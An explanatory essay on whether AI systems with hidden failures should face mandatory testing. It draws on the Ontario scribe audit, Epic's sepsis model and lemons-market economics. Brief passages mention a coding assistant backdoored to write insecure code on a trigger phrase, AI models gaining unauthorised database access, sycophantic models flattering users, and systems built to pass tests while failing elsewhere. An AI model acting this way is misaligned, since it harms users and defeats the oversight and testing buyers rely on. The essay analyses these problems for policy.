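# Mandatory testing or reputation: how to govern AI systems whose failures buyers cannot see

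## Hidden failures in AI systems, and the ways of dealing with them

Companies that build AI systems usually know more about how those systems fail than the hospitals, banks and public agencies that buy them. Economists call this an *information asymmetry*. Developers miss some failures too, and some failures hurt people who had no part in the sale. Governments can require developers to test their systems before release, or they can rely on looser arrangements, such as the seller's reputation, published test results, certificates from independent bodies, monitoring of systems in use, and lawsuits after the harm. Mandatory testing needs a justification because testing costs money and delays useful products, and a bad system can pass a poor test.

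The choice is still open in December 2026. Six American AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They have also agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills drafted by members of Congress that would let the government block dangerous models.

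### Two scribes that look alike

A hospital wants to buy an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note for the doctor. Two products, A and B, cost the same. Each vendor runs its product on two sample recordings, and neither product makes an error. The hospital cannot see that A writes down the wrong drug in one consultation out of 10,000, and B in one out of 500. Over 50,000 consultations a year, that means 5 wrong drugs with A and 100 with B. The demonstrations were very unlikely to reveal this difference, since the probability that B writes down the wrong drug at least once in two recordings is 1 − 0.998², or about 0.4%. B has a *hidden failure mode*, which is a way of going wrong that a buyer cannot see before purchase and may not recognise in use.

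The error rates are invented, but the procedure is close to a real one. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, approved 20 vendors of AI scribes for doctors and other health professionals to buy from. The accuracy test used the same two simulated recordings for every bidder. Vendors processed them offline and submitted the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. The agency did not ask for a live demonstration. In this test, nine of the 20 approved systems made up information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one recording. Participants in discussions at the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, pointed out that these results cover tools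 in use up to summer 2025 and that accuracy changes quickly. This is a fair caution about the figures, but it also means that the results of any single round of testing become outdated.

Differences of this kind do not depend on a careless procurement agency. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, gave 24 AI systems, 20 of them general or medical language models and four of them specialised clinical tools, a set of cases that primary care doctors had sent to specialists for advice. Panels of physicians had rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases drew advice that could do severe harm if a doctor followed it as given. Language models now score so well on tests of medical knowledge that a hospital choosing by exam results would have little warning of an eightfold spread. (Doing nothing at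 all carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of the cases, so even the worst system beat inaction.)

### Who can see what

The *developer* can run its system as often as it likes, hears complaints from every customer, and knows how much testing it did. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) notes that outsiders cannot discover the extent of testing without inside information. But developers also have blind spots. Privacy rules keep real patient records out of most AI companies' hands, as Wu and colleagues note. A company without such records may have no good way to measure how its model behaves on them.

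The *deploying business*, which puts the system to use, is usually a buyer in medicine. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, surveyed 2,203 hospitals and found that 73% used AI to document consultations in 2025. Of the hospitals using generative AI, 85% had tools from third-party developers, and 29% said they had developed some themselves, probably in most cases by adapting a commercial model. A hospital sees only its own cases, and it learns from them only if someone checks them. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that, among hospitals using machine learning in 2024, 70.7% checked accuracy for all or most of their models and 58.1% went on monitoring after installation. Checks can uncover poor performance. When outside researchers tested a widely known model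 for predicting sepsis, sold by the records company Epic, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, which *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes as far below the advertised performance.

The *end user* is the doctor who signs the note. She was in the room and can compare the draft with what she remembers, so she should catch a wrong drug. She is less likely to notice an omission, because an incomplete answer looks like a complete one. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues counted. Ontario's doctors had guidelines telling them to review each note, but the software didn't require them to confirm that they had.

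A *bystander* neither made the system nor bought it. Patients count as bystanders here, even though the hospital exists to treat them, because they did not choose the scribe and may never read the note. Nobody had reported harm to a patient from the Ontario scribes when the audit appeared, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. There may have been no harm, or a patient who received the wrong treatment may have had no way to trace it to a line of software-written text. Other bystanders have no dealings with the buyer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models have gained unauthorised access to external databases, whose owners had no say in how the models were built or used.

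A regulator sees what firms hand over and what the law entitles it to inspect. It usually starts at a disadvantage because AI companies hold much of the technical expertise. Supply Ontario, a purchasing body, was in a similar position. Eleven of the 20 vendors it approved had submitted no outside audit report or security certificate, though all 20 declared that they kept the necessary documents.

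### The institutions

A seller's *reputation* is what buyers believe about it from its past conduct, together with the future profit that depends on that belief. Reputation gives B's maker a reason to fix the drug errors only if someone discovers the errors and hospitals connect them with B.

Under *voluntary disclosure*, the developer chooses whether to publish its test results. The weakness is that it can publish them selectively. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Life Gives You AI* that providers generally gain by showing favourable results and withholding the rest.

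In *certification*, an independent body, rather than the seller, states that a product or firm meets a set standard. Sellers normally seek certification voluntarily, though some governments make it compulsory. Cihon and colleagues distinguish four roles: the assessor, who examines the product; the certifier, who issues the statement; the applicant; and the audience that relies on the result. The distinction matters because one firm can fill several of these roles. In the first stage of Ontario's procurement, vendors simply attested that they met the requirements, which amounts to self-certification and creates a conflict of interest.

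*Compulsory testing* means that the law requires a developer to carry out or submit to *pre-deployment evaluation*, which is testing for capabilities, defects and dangers before anyone releases the system or puts it to use. A testing clause in a hospital group's contracts is not compulsory in this sense, because a vendor who dislikes the clause can sell elsewhere.

*Post-market monitoring* starts once the system is in use. It involves collecting evidence of failures through incident reports and audits, and acting on it, if necessary by recalling the product. *Liability* makes a party pay for harm it has caused. It works partly through the courts and partly because insurers and contracting parties anticipate court rulings when they set premiums and terms. Some AI vendors already offer customers unlimited indemnities to keep up sales (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025, *AI Governance through Markets*).

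Tomei and colleagues make a broad case for market-based governance of AI, especially through insurance, auditing, procurement standards and investors' due diligence. They argue that these mechanisms enforce themselves because capital moves away from firms that look risky. They do not claim that markets alone would protect the public. One reason for caution is that reputation, monitoring and, for the most part, liability rely on information from failures that have already happened. That may be tolerable when the failure is a wrong word in a routine note, but it is much less so when a single failure could be a disaster.

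### Three kinds of compulsory testing

People who argue about "mandatory testing" often have different laws in mind, and the differences decide what the testing can achieve.

Under a bare *duty to test*, the developer must run the tests but may keep the results private. If the test is large enough, B's maker now learns about the one error in 500. It may then repair the fault, or it may keep selling the system without telling the hospital.

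Under a *duty to test and publish*, the hospital learns the figure too, so it can choose A or pay less for B. The duty does not prevent the hospital from buying B.

*Approval regulation* also gives the regulator a veto. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating the most capable AI models, defines it as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, without a regulator's explicit approval based on experiments that demonstrate safety. If the regulator allows at most one wrong drug per 1,000 consultations, B cannot be sold, even to a hospital that knows the risk and would accept it for a lower price. How well this works depends on whether the regulator has set the right limit and whether the test measures the right thing.

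Ontario's procurement shows how easily one of these arrangements can be mistaken for another. It had tests, expert evaluators and a list of approved vendors, as approval regulation would, but accuracy counted for only 4% of the total score, against 30% for a vendor's presence in Ontario, and had no pass mark of its own. A bidder that scored zero for accuracy, system security and bias controls could still have earned 437 of the 530 points, when it needed only 371. The evaluators recorded the invented findings and the wrong drugs, but the scoring rule gave their comments almost no influence on which vendors were approved.

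### Three problems behind one complaint

The complaint that buyers cannot trust AI systems covers at least three situations, and the pair of scribes can illustrate each of them.

In the first case, B's maker knows the error rate and the hospital does not. This is information asymmetry in the strict sense, and the natural remedy is to give buyers the information, through disclosure or a certificate they have reason to believe. A ban looks excessive, because an informed hospital would avoid B on its own. Erlei and colleagues found some experimental support for disclosure. They let participants delegate tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, to AI systems from a pool that contained good and bad ones. Showing each system's accuracy score, while still hiding a second measure of quality, improved people's choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. However, the experimenters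 supplied the scores, so no seller could inflate them, and misjudging a hotel review is much less serious than misrecording a drug.

Under *shared ignorance*, by contrast, nobody has measured B's error rate, including its developer. An honest developer has nothing to disclose and a certifier has nothing to certify until somebody produces the knowledge, through testing or research before release or through monitoring after it. A duty to test seems useful here, particularly if developers would rather not know the error rate, but on its own it turns shared ignorance into information asymmetry, because the developer then knows the rate and the hospital still does not. It also assumes that a suitable test exists. Wu and colleagues point out that experts who review a sample of answers can judge those answers, but cannot systematically detect the rare, severe failures that matter most. Legislators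 face a similar problem, which Ziosi and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. They may entrench ineffective policy if they write rules too early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait for proof.

*Third-party harm*, meaning harm to people who neither made nor bought the system, can persist even when everybody is fully informed. Suppose that B now costs the hospital $100,000 a year less than A, and that each wrong drug costs the hospital $500 in corrections and the patient $3,000 in harm. B's 95 additional errors cost the hospital $47,500, so it still saves $52,500 by knowingly buying the less accurate system, while its patients lose $285,000. Publishing the error rate would not change the hospital's decision unless patients could read it and go elsewhere. Liability would, since a hospital that had to bear the full $3,500 per error would face $332,500 in extra costs to save $100,000.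 Approval regulation would also change the outcome, by taking B off the market. *Certified Safe* bases part of its case on third-party harm, arguing that large-scale risks from advanced AI spread across whole populations while developers and users collect most of the gains.

On this view, the remedy for asymmetry is information, the remedy for ignorance is investigation, and the remedy for harm to outsiders is liability or a veto, so hidden quality alone does not justify approval regulation. But even asymmetry alone may call for a veto if hospitals cannot use an honest error rate or sellers can corrupt whoever certifies it. If no affordable test finds the rare failures, mandatory testing produces little beyond paperwork. Liability can replace approval only where victims can trace the harm to its source and the firm responsible can afford to pay for it.

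## Which AI failures buyers can detect

Reputation, contracts and lawsuits all depend on somebody noticing that a system has failed. That can take anywhere from less than a minute to decades, and economists have classified products by how easily buyers can detect failures since the 1970s.

Phillip Nelson, in *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), separated *search qualities*, which a buyer can judge before paying, from *experience qualities*, which she learns only by using the product. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists: The Economics of Credence Goods*, give the examples of clothes, which a shopper can try on before buying, and wine, which she has to open first. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added *credence qualities*, which remain expensive to judge even after purchase. Their typical case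 was repair, where a car owner whose engine runs again knows that the fault is gone but not whether the mechanic needed to replace the part. Medicine has the same problem. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This gap is what one would expect if surgeons recommend fewer doubtful operations to patients who can judge the need for them, though doctors may simply dislike surgery.

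Cihon and colleagues use a further class, *Potemkin attributes*, which outsiders cannot identify however long they use the product, because the evidence is inside the firm. The idea comes from research on food labels in *The Reliability of Certification* (Jahn, Schramm and Spiller, 2005). For example, an egg from a caged hen can look and taste like any other egg. In AI, one example is how extensively a developer has tested its system.

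### Sorting AI failures

Seven kinds of AI failure, each with an invented example, fall into these classes roughly as follows.

| Failure | Example | Class | What a buyer needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or clumsy output | A scribe takes ten minutes to return a note | Search | A free trial |
| Frequent factual errors | A shop's chatbot misstates the returns policy in one answer out of 20 | Experience | A few days of use, and knowledge of the policy |
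| Rare severe errors | A scribe writes down ten times the right dose in one note out of 100,000 | Credence | Checked records of several hundred thousand notes |
| Subtly bad advice | A chatbot assures a user who started a quarrel that the other person is to blame | Credence | An independent judgement of the quarrel |
| Bias across many users | A hiring tool scores older applicants slightly below equally qualified younger ones | Credence | The scores of many applicants, side by side |
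| Defects under unusual conditions | A coding assistant writes insecure code when a request contains a certain phrase | Credence, or Potemkin if someone planted the defect | Luck, or inside knowledge of the phrase |
| Dangerous capabilities | A model can break into other companies' servers | Mostly credence | Expert testing, for which the buyer has little reason to pay |

The class of a failure depends on the buyer as well as on the failure itself. Factual errors are an experience quality only for someone who knows the facts. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied Reddit users who took legal problems to AI systems, and found people acting on the advice because it sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them. A minority checked it first, by comparing several models or asking an online community. A lawyer would have caught some of the errors immediately.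 Comparing models takes little effort and probably helps, but it doesn't reveal mistakes the models share.

Users' own experience can mislead them when an AI's advice is subtly bad. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on posts by people whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong. In 51% of these cases, the models told the writers they were not at fault. The study then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more candid one. Those who talked to the flattering model came away 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Newer models may flatter less, but buyers who judge such a product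 by their own satisfaction would still prefer the worse one.

The boundary between credence and Potemkin attributes is not always clear. Cihon and colleagues classify safety against rare threats as a credence attribute but a system's security as a Potemkin attribute. Both classifications can be right, because outsiders can learn something about a system's defences by attacking it but cannot see how the company guards its own servers.

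Nelson's classes fit dangerous capabilities badly because they describe what buyers learn about a product they pay for. A buyer may want a model because it is good at finding security holes, but the owner of a server it breaks into has never used the model and so has no experience of it to learn from.

### The arithmetic of rarity

Suppose a system makes a severe error once in 100,000 uses, and a buyer uses it 20 times a day. She will see an error about once every 14 years on average, and her chance of seeing one in the first year is 7%. If a rival product is ten times worse, with one error in 10,000 uses, that chance is still only 52%, so nearly half of its buyers would have no error to report after a year. She would have to use the better product for 41 years to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error.

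A developer whose system handles 100 million uses a day has 1,000 of these errors to find every day. Staff who read 10,000 conversations picked at random would have less than a 10% chance of finding even one. An automated filter can read every conversation, but if it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it produces about 100,000 false alarms a day, and at most 1% of what it flags is a real error. The developer is better placed than buyers to find these errors, but it has to search for them and can choose not to.

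Some developers look for failures that their customers cannot detect. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study whose team included researchers at Anthropic, used automated analysis to examine 1.5 million conversations with the company's model Claude. It looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. The most common severe problem, a risk of false beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. No customer could have measured that rate. The researchers mostly could not see what users did afterwards, so they measured the potential for harm more than harm itself. Users gave a thumbs-up to the problematic conversations more often than to ordinary ones, so a developer that relied on user ratings would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

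Sharma and colleagues also found that the problems were concentrated in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, whereas the arithmetic treats errors as evenly spread. Someone who asks Claude daily about a failing marriage could therefore encounter them much sooner than the average rate implies, while a firm that uses it only to write software might never encounter them.

Buyers can shorten the wait by pooling their experience. A thousand buyers with 20 uses a day each would meet the one-in-100,000 error every five days, or 73 times a year. That is enough to notice a pattern, provided that people recognise the errors and report them. If they recognise one in ten and report one in ten of those, there would be one report every 16 months. With 100,000 buyers and the same habits, there would be 73 a year. Buyers also need to know how many uses the reports are drawn from, or they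 cannot tell a bad product from a popular one. If the developer replaces its model every few months, the count has to start again each time.

Cihon and colleagues argue that an organised third party can collect the observations that individual users lack. Pooling observations works well for detecting rare errors and bias. It helps much less with flattering advice, because a larger pool of satisfied users only produces more praise, and it doesn't help at all with Potemkin attributes.

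### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. In 2018 the health records company Epic released a model that gives every patient a risk score every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic had built and checked the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model's information sheet reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, meaning the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it.

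*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) produced the figure of 0.63 by comparing the scores with what happened to 27,697 patients during 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alerts concerned a patient who had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already spotted many of the patients the model flagged, so its added value was smaller still. It picked out only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

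Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was correct on its own definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from the moment a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis doctors would recognise, and when. A hospital that read only the headline figure would not have known that it measured this rather than how well the model predicted sepsis itself.

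Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested Epic's sepsis model in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Becker's Hospital Review reported that accuracy was 62% on data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53%, close to chance, on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the model's predictions partly reflected doctors' own judgement that a patient might have sepsis. Epic replied that other organisations, using the model in different clinical settings, had published evidence of better outcomes for patients.

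The episode shows that one product can have flaws in two classes. Excessive alerts are an experience quality, and buyers reacted to them. Doctors tuned the alerts out or hospitals switched them off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. The missed cases were a credence quality. Nothing appears on the screen when the model misses a patient, and an alert that arrives just after the doctor has begun to worry looks like a confirmation. Uncovering these failures took a research team, a year of records and an independent definition of sepsis.

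Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one on the same patients. This time, the results supported Epic's own figures for the new model, 0.83 to 0.86. The alerts are still a burden, because with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

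The product improved after outsiders exposed its flaws, and the exposure may well be part of the reason, but the correction was slow. The Michigan results appeared three years after the first release, and the first large outside test of the second version came more than three years after that one. In August 2025 Epic reported that 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using the new model, while more than 100 organisations still ran the old one.

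### What large buyers can test for themselves

The Michigan study also supports an objection to this whole argument. Hospital groups, banks and government departments buy most of the important AI systems. They have data, technical staff and lawyers, so they can find out what they are getting, even if shoppers cannot.

Large buyers can find out a good deal about how a system fails. A bank that runs a million queries a day would encounter a one-in-100,000 error about ten times a day, though it would still have to recognise it. A large buyer can also run a system on its own past cases before buying. For some questions this is better than any test the developer could run. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) records that scores for Epic's first sepsis model in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to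 0.83. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that it did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. Even with the second version, the score at which the model caught 60% of cases was 14 out of 100 at one health system and 37 at another, so a national test could not have shown either of them where to set its alarm.

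But the same variation makes one hospital's result a poor guide for the next, and buyers cannot see much of what the developer can, including the training data, unpublished test results and other customers' complaints. Testing does not necessarily become easier once the system is running. Wong, Currey and colleagues defined sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and they acknowledge that the alerts may have prompted some of those orders and so inflated the model's measured accuracy. Even so, sepsis prediction is relatively easy to test, because the model produces a single number and the records eventually show, more or less, whether it was right. A clinical note or a legal memo has no such outcome to check against.

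Some information is open to everyone but too expensive to obtain. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) gives the example of Volkswagen, which from 2008 sold diesel cars that ran cleanly in the official emissions test but polluted more on the road. Regulators and buyers had the cars and could have discovered the deception at any time by measuring differently. But a car can run under endlessly many conditions, any test covers only a few of them, and Volkswagen knew which ones the official test covered. Some reports on Fiat's diesel engines described emission controls that switched off after 22 minutes, slightly longer than the 20-minute German test.

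Buchsbaum and colleagues prove a general version of this for AI. If a task has infinitely many possible inputs, then for any finite test they can construct a system that answers every test item correctly and everything else incorrectly. This is a worst case. When a developer has not built its system around the test, ordinary sampling gives a fair estimate of performance, although it can still miss rare errors. A buyer therefore has to keep its test cases secret and replace any that leak, which adds to the cost.

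Buyers don't always use published information. A report from NIST, the American standards agency, reviewed studies that compared the prices of consumer goods with their ratings in product-testing magazines. The average rank correlation was 0.36 in the 1960s and 0.27 in the 1970s, so a higher price was a weak sign of higher quality, even though anyone could have bought the magazines. Shoppers who ignore the ratings may be acting sensibly if comparing products would take more time than a better product is worth to them.

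For large buyers, the greater difficulty is that a test result is useful to every buyer once it exists. Suppose a thorough test of an AI scribe costs $300,000 and the result is worth $20,000 to each of 500 hospitals. Together they would gain $10 million, but no single hospital has a reason to pay, and each does best by waiting for another to do so. They may all run a small check instead. If each check costs $2,000, the hospitals spend $1 million in total, more than three times the price of the thorough test, and every check could still miss the rare errors. So the accuracy checks reported in 2024 by most hospitals that use machine learning offer only limited reassurance.

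Michigan paid for findings that every other hospital could then read for free, but its researchers work in a university, where publishing such a result earns them credit. A community hospital gets nothing comparable, and might prefer to keep a bad result to itself and use it in negotiating its next contract. Buyers could share the cost of testing through a joint purchasing body, but Supply Ontario, which was in a position to do this and had every reason to test thoroughly, used only two recordings.

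## Whether hidden quality drives out safer AI products

A developer that makes its system safer has to recover the cost from buyers, but buyers who cannot see the difference have no reason to pay for it. Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* that this can drive good products off the market, a process economists call *adverse selection*. His example was used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). Applied to AI, the argument has six premises.

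1. AI systems differ in safety, and each seller knows how safe its own system is, while buyers do not.
2. A safe system costs more to supply than an unsafe one.
3. Buyers know what share of the systems on sale is safe, and will pay what the average system is worth to them.
4. Safe and unsafe systems therefore sell at the same price.
5. Sellers withdraw a system that costs more to supply than it earns.
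6. No seller can prove that its system is safe.

It follows that safe systems disappear whenever the average system is worth less to a buyer than a safe one costs to supply.

Suppose a safe system is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to supply, while an unsafe one is worth 40 and costs 30. If a share *q* of the systems is safe and buyers cannot tell which, they will pay up to 100*q* + 40(1 − *q*), or 40 + 60*q*. This covers the safe sellers' cost only if *q* is at least two thirds. If half the systems are safe, the price is 70, and safe sellers lose 10 on every sale. They leave, buyers realise that only unsafe systems remain, and the price falls to 40. With 100 systems and a buyer for each, the total gain from trade is then 500, compared with 1,500 if buyers could see quality (50 × 20 plus 50 × 10). The unsafe sellers are also worse off, because their profit per sale falls from 40 to 10.

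When quality comes in many grades, trade can stop entirely. In Akerlof's example, rescaled, the quality of cars runs evenly from 0 to 100. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 60, only owners of cars below 60 will sell. The average car on offer has a quality of 30 and is worth 45 to buyers, so they refuse. If the price drops to 45, owners of cars above 45 withdraw them, and the average quality falls to 22.5, worth about 34 to buyers. At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of that price to buyers, so nobody trades.

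### Why a seller would pay for safety

So far we have assumed that each seller's product is fixed. In practice, developers decide how much to spend on safety, and if buyers cannot observe that spending, a developer can cut it without losing customers. This is *moral hazard*, and it can ruin a market that initially works well.

Suppose that 90% of systems are safe, so that the price is 94 and safe sellers make a profit. If one of 1,000 equally large sellers secretly drops its safety work, average quality barely changes, so the price falls by only 0.06 while the seller saves 50. Akerlof pointed out that the reward for good quality goes mostly to the whole group of sellers, and hardly at all to the one that provides it. Even with only two sellers, the one that cuts safety lowers the price by 30 and still saves 50. Only a monopolist would lose more than it saved, because its own product is the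 average and the price would fall by 60. So when sellers can choose their quality, a market in which more than two thirds of systems are safe is no more secure than any other.

Businesses that rent AI models over the internet face a simple version of this problem, because a provider could quietly substitute a cheaper model for the one advertised. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined how a customer could detect the substitution. Tests that looked only at the model's text were weak, especially against subtle substitutions. The probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words gave stronger evidence, but customers often cannot get them. The study shows that providers have the opportunity to cheat, but it does not measure how many do.

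Developers may also spend too little on safety when buyers can see how safe a product is. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its model to run a chatbot. The developer invests in safety first and then bargains with each firm over the fee. By then it has paid the full cost, but it must share the benefit with the firms, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. The competing firms, by contrast, generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. The analysis excludes catastrophes, but for ordinary errors it suggests that telling buyers everything would not fully correct a developer's incentives.

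### Minimum quality standards

A government could respond by banning the worst products. Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, found that this raises welfare in a number of cases, though it is not generally the best solution. The blog Healthcare Economist explains his model using doctors. Better doctors have better alternatives, so they need higher fees to stay in practice, but patients pay every doctor the same because they know only the average quality. A minimum standard raises the average quality and therefore the fee, which can bring better doctors back. However, patients lose some doctors who were below the standard but still worth seeing.

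Akerlof's car market, in which no cars were sold, shows both effects. The table assumes 100 cars spread evenly over the range of quality and enough buyers to bid the price up to what the average car is worth to them.

| Minimum quality | Cars sold | Price | Total gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 0 |
| 20 | Quality 20 to 60 | 60 | 800 |
| 34 | Quality 34 to 100 | 100.5 | 2,211 |
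| 60 | Quality 60 to 100 | 120 | 1,600 |

If buyers could see quality, the gain would be 2,500. A standard of 34 recovers most of that gain, because it raises average quality just enough that the owners of the best cars will sell. A higher standard only bans cars that people would have been glad to trade.

Leland also warned that an industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. In the table, raising the standard from 34 to 60 destroys more than a quarter of the total gain, but every owner who can still sell receives 19.5 more. If the leading AI developers wrote the safety tests, they could likewise gain from requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. Gehrig and Jost (1995) are more hopeful about self-regulation. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, they find that sellers may want to set and enforce standards themselves, particularly if the group is small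 and can monitor its members cheaply. The small number of leading AI developers favours such an arrangement, but hidden failures are expensive to monitor.

According to Healthcare Economist, a minimum standard helps most when buyers care a lot about quality, demand falls little as the price rises, and extra quality costs little to provide. Hospitals buying AI scribes probably meet the first condition. Whether AI meets the last condition depends on the failure. A developer can remove some errors with a little more training but may not know how to remove others. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed with Leland that hidden quality generally produces a lemons market. But he showed that a minimum standard may or may not improve such a market, so evidence of one is not enough to justify a standard.

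*Minimum Quality Standards and Asymmetric Information* (Chambers and Weiss, 1990) proves that if better quality costs more to produce and no outsider can verify it, the best feasible policy never includes a minimum standard, short of closing the market. In the paper's example, poor oranges cost less to grow, so under the best policy their growers produce more, and a small crop is a sign of good fruit. Banning poor oranges removes this signal. The proof does not carry over well to AI, because serving one more customer costs a developer roughly the same however carefully it tested the model, so the quantity sold reveals little about safety. But the assumption that outsiders cannot verify quality still matters, because a regulator cannot enforce a safety standard if nobody can measure whether a product meets it.

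Models of AI regulation also disagree about weak standards. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that setting a low minimum safety level can leave a product less safe than setting none, because the developer of a general model and the firms that adapt it adjust their spending in response. Tsoy models the competition between those firms in more detail and finds no such effect. In his model, a minimum safety level raises investment, but a strict one may slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

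### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

In the delegation experiment by Erlei and colleagues, 330 people recruited online each made ten decisions on each of three tasks: judging whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the participant's group. Each right answer earned a small payment.

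Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and a third of the bad ones. A seventh group, which had nine bad systems and one good one, also saw a data quality score, and the two scores together identified the good system with certainty. The first six groups had 50 people each, and the seventh had 30.

The researchers compared these choices with those of an ideal participant who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises her expected earnings. With six bad systems, for example, four good and two bad ones have a high score, so a high-scoring system has a two-thirds chance of being good. Its chance of being right is ⅔ × 90% + ⅓ × 15%, or 65%. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, so the ideal participant delegates if she can see the scores. If she can't see them, a system she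 picks has a 45% chance of being right, so she decides for herself. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table. The last column combines the participants who saw no scores with those who saw accuracy scores.

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance of a right answer, choosing blindly | Chance of a right answer, choosing by accuracy score | Decisions people delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% | 60% |
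| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% | 33% |

The ideal participant would have delegated every decision in the first row and none in the last. Real participants adjusted in the same direction, but much too little. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates hardly improved over 30 rounds.

Seeing accuracy scores did not make people delegate more often, but it helped them avoid bad systems. They got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten when there were three bad systems, and 0.8 more when there were six. When there were nine, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. People with full information got about three more answers right in every ten than people with none. Yet they delegated only 58% of their decisions to a system they could see was right 90% of the time, and so earned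 roughly a fifth less than if they had always delegated. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and distrust of AI as explanations, but the experiment did not separate them.

The experiment tested buyers and had no real sellers. Prices were fixed, and no developer could leave the market or cut its spending on safety, so the experiment could not show good systems disappearing. It also renewed the pool of systems after every decision, so participants could not return to one that had worked well for them. In other respects, their task was easier than a real buyer's, because they found out immediately whether each answer was right and bad systems failed 85% of the time. If people learn so little under these conditions, they are unlikely to learn much about an error that occurs once in 100,000 uses.

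### How well the premises fit the AI market

Akerlof's argument that sellers withdraw better products fits AI only in part. Developers usually know more than buyers, but Leeson, in *A Normal Market*, describes markets in which both sides share the same false information, which he thinks were ubiquitous in the past. Adverse selection does not arise in such a market, because sellers of better products do not know that the price is too low for them. Similarly, Akerlof argued that trade goes ahead if buyers and sellers share the same estimate of quality. A developer as ignorant as its customers would therefore not withdraw a safe system, but it would also gain nothing by paying for tests whose results its customers could not see.

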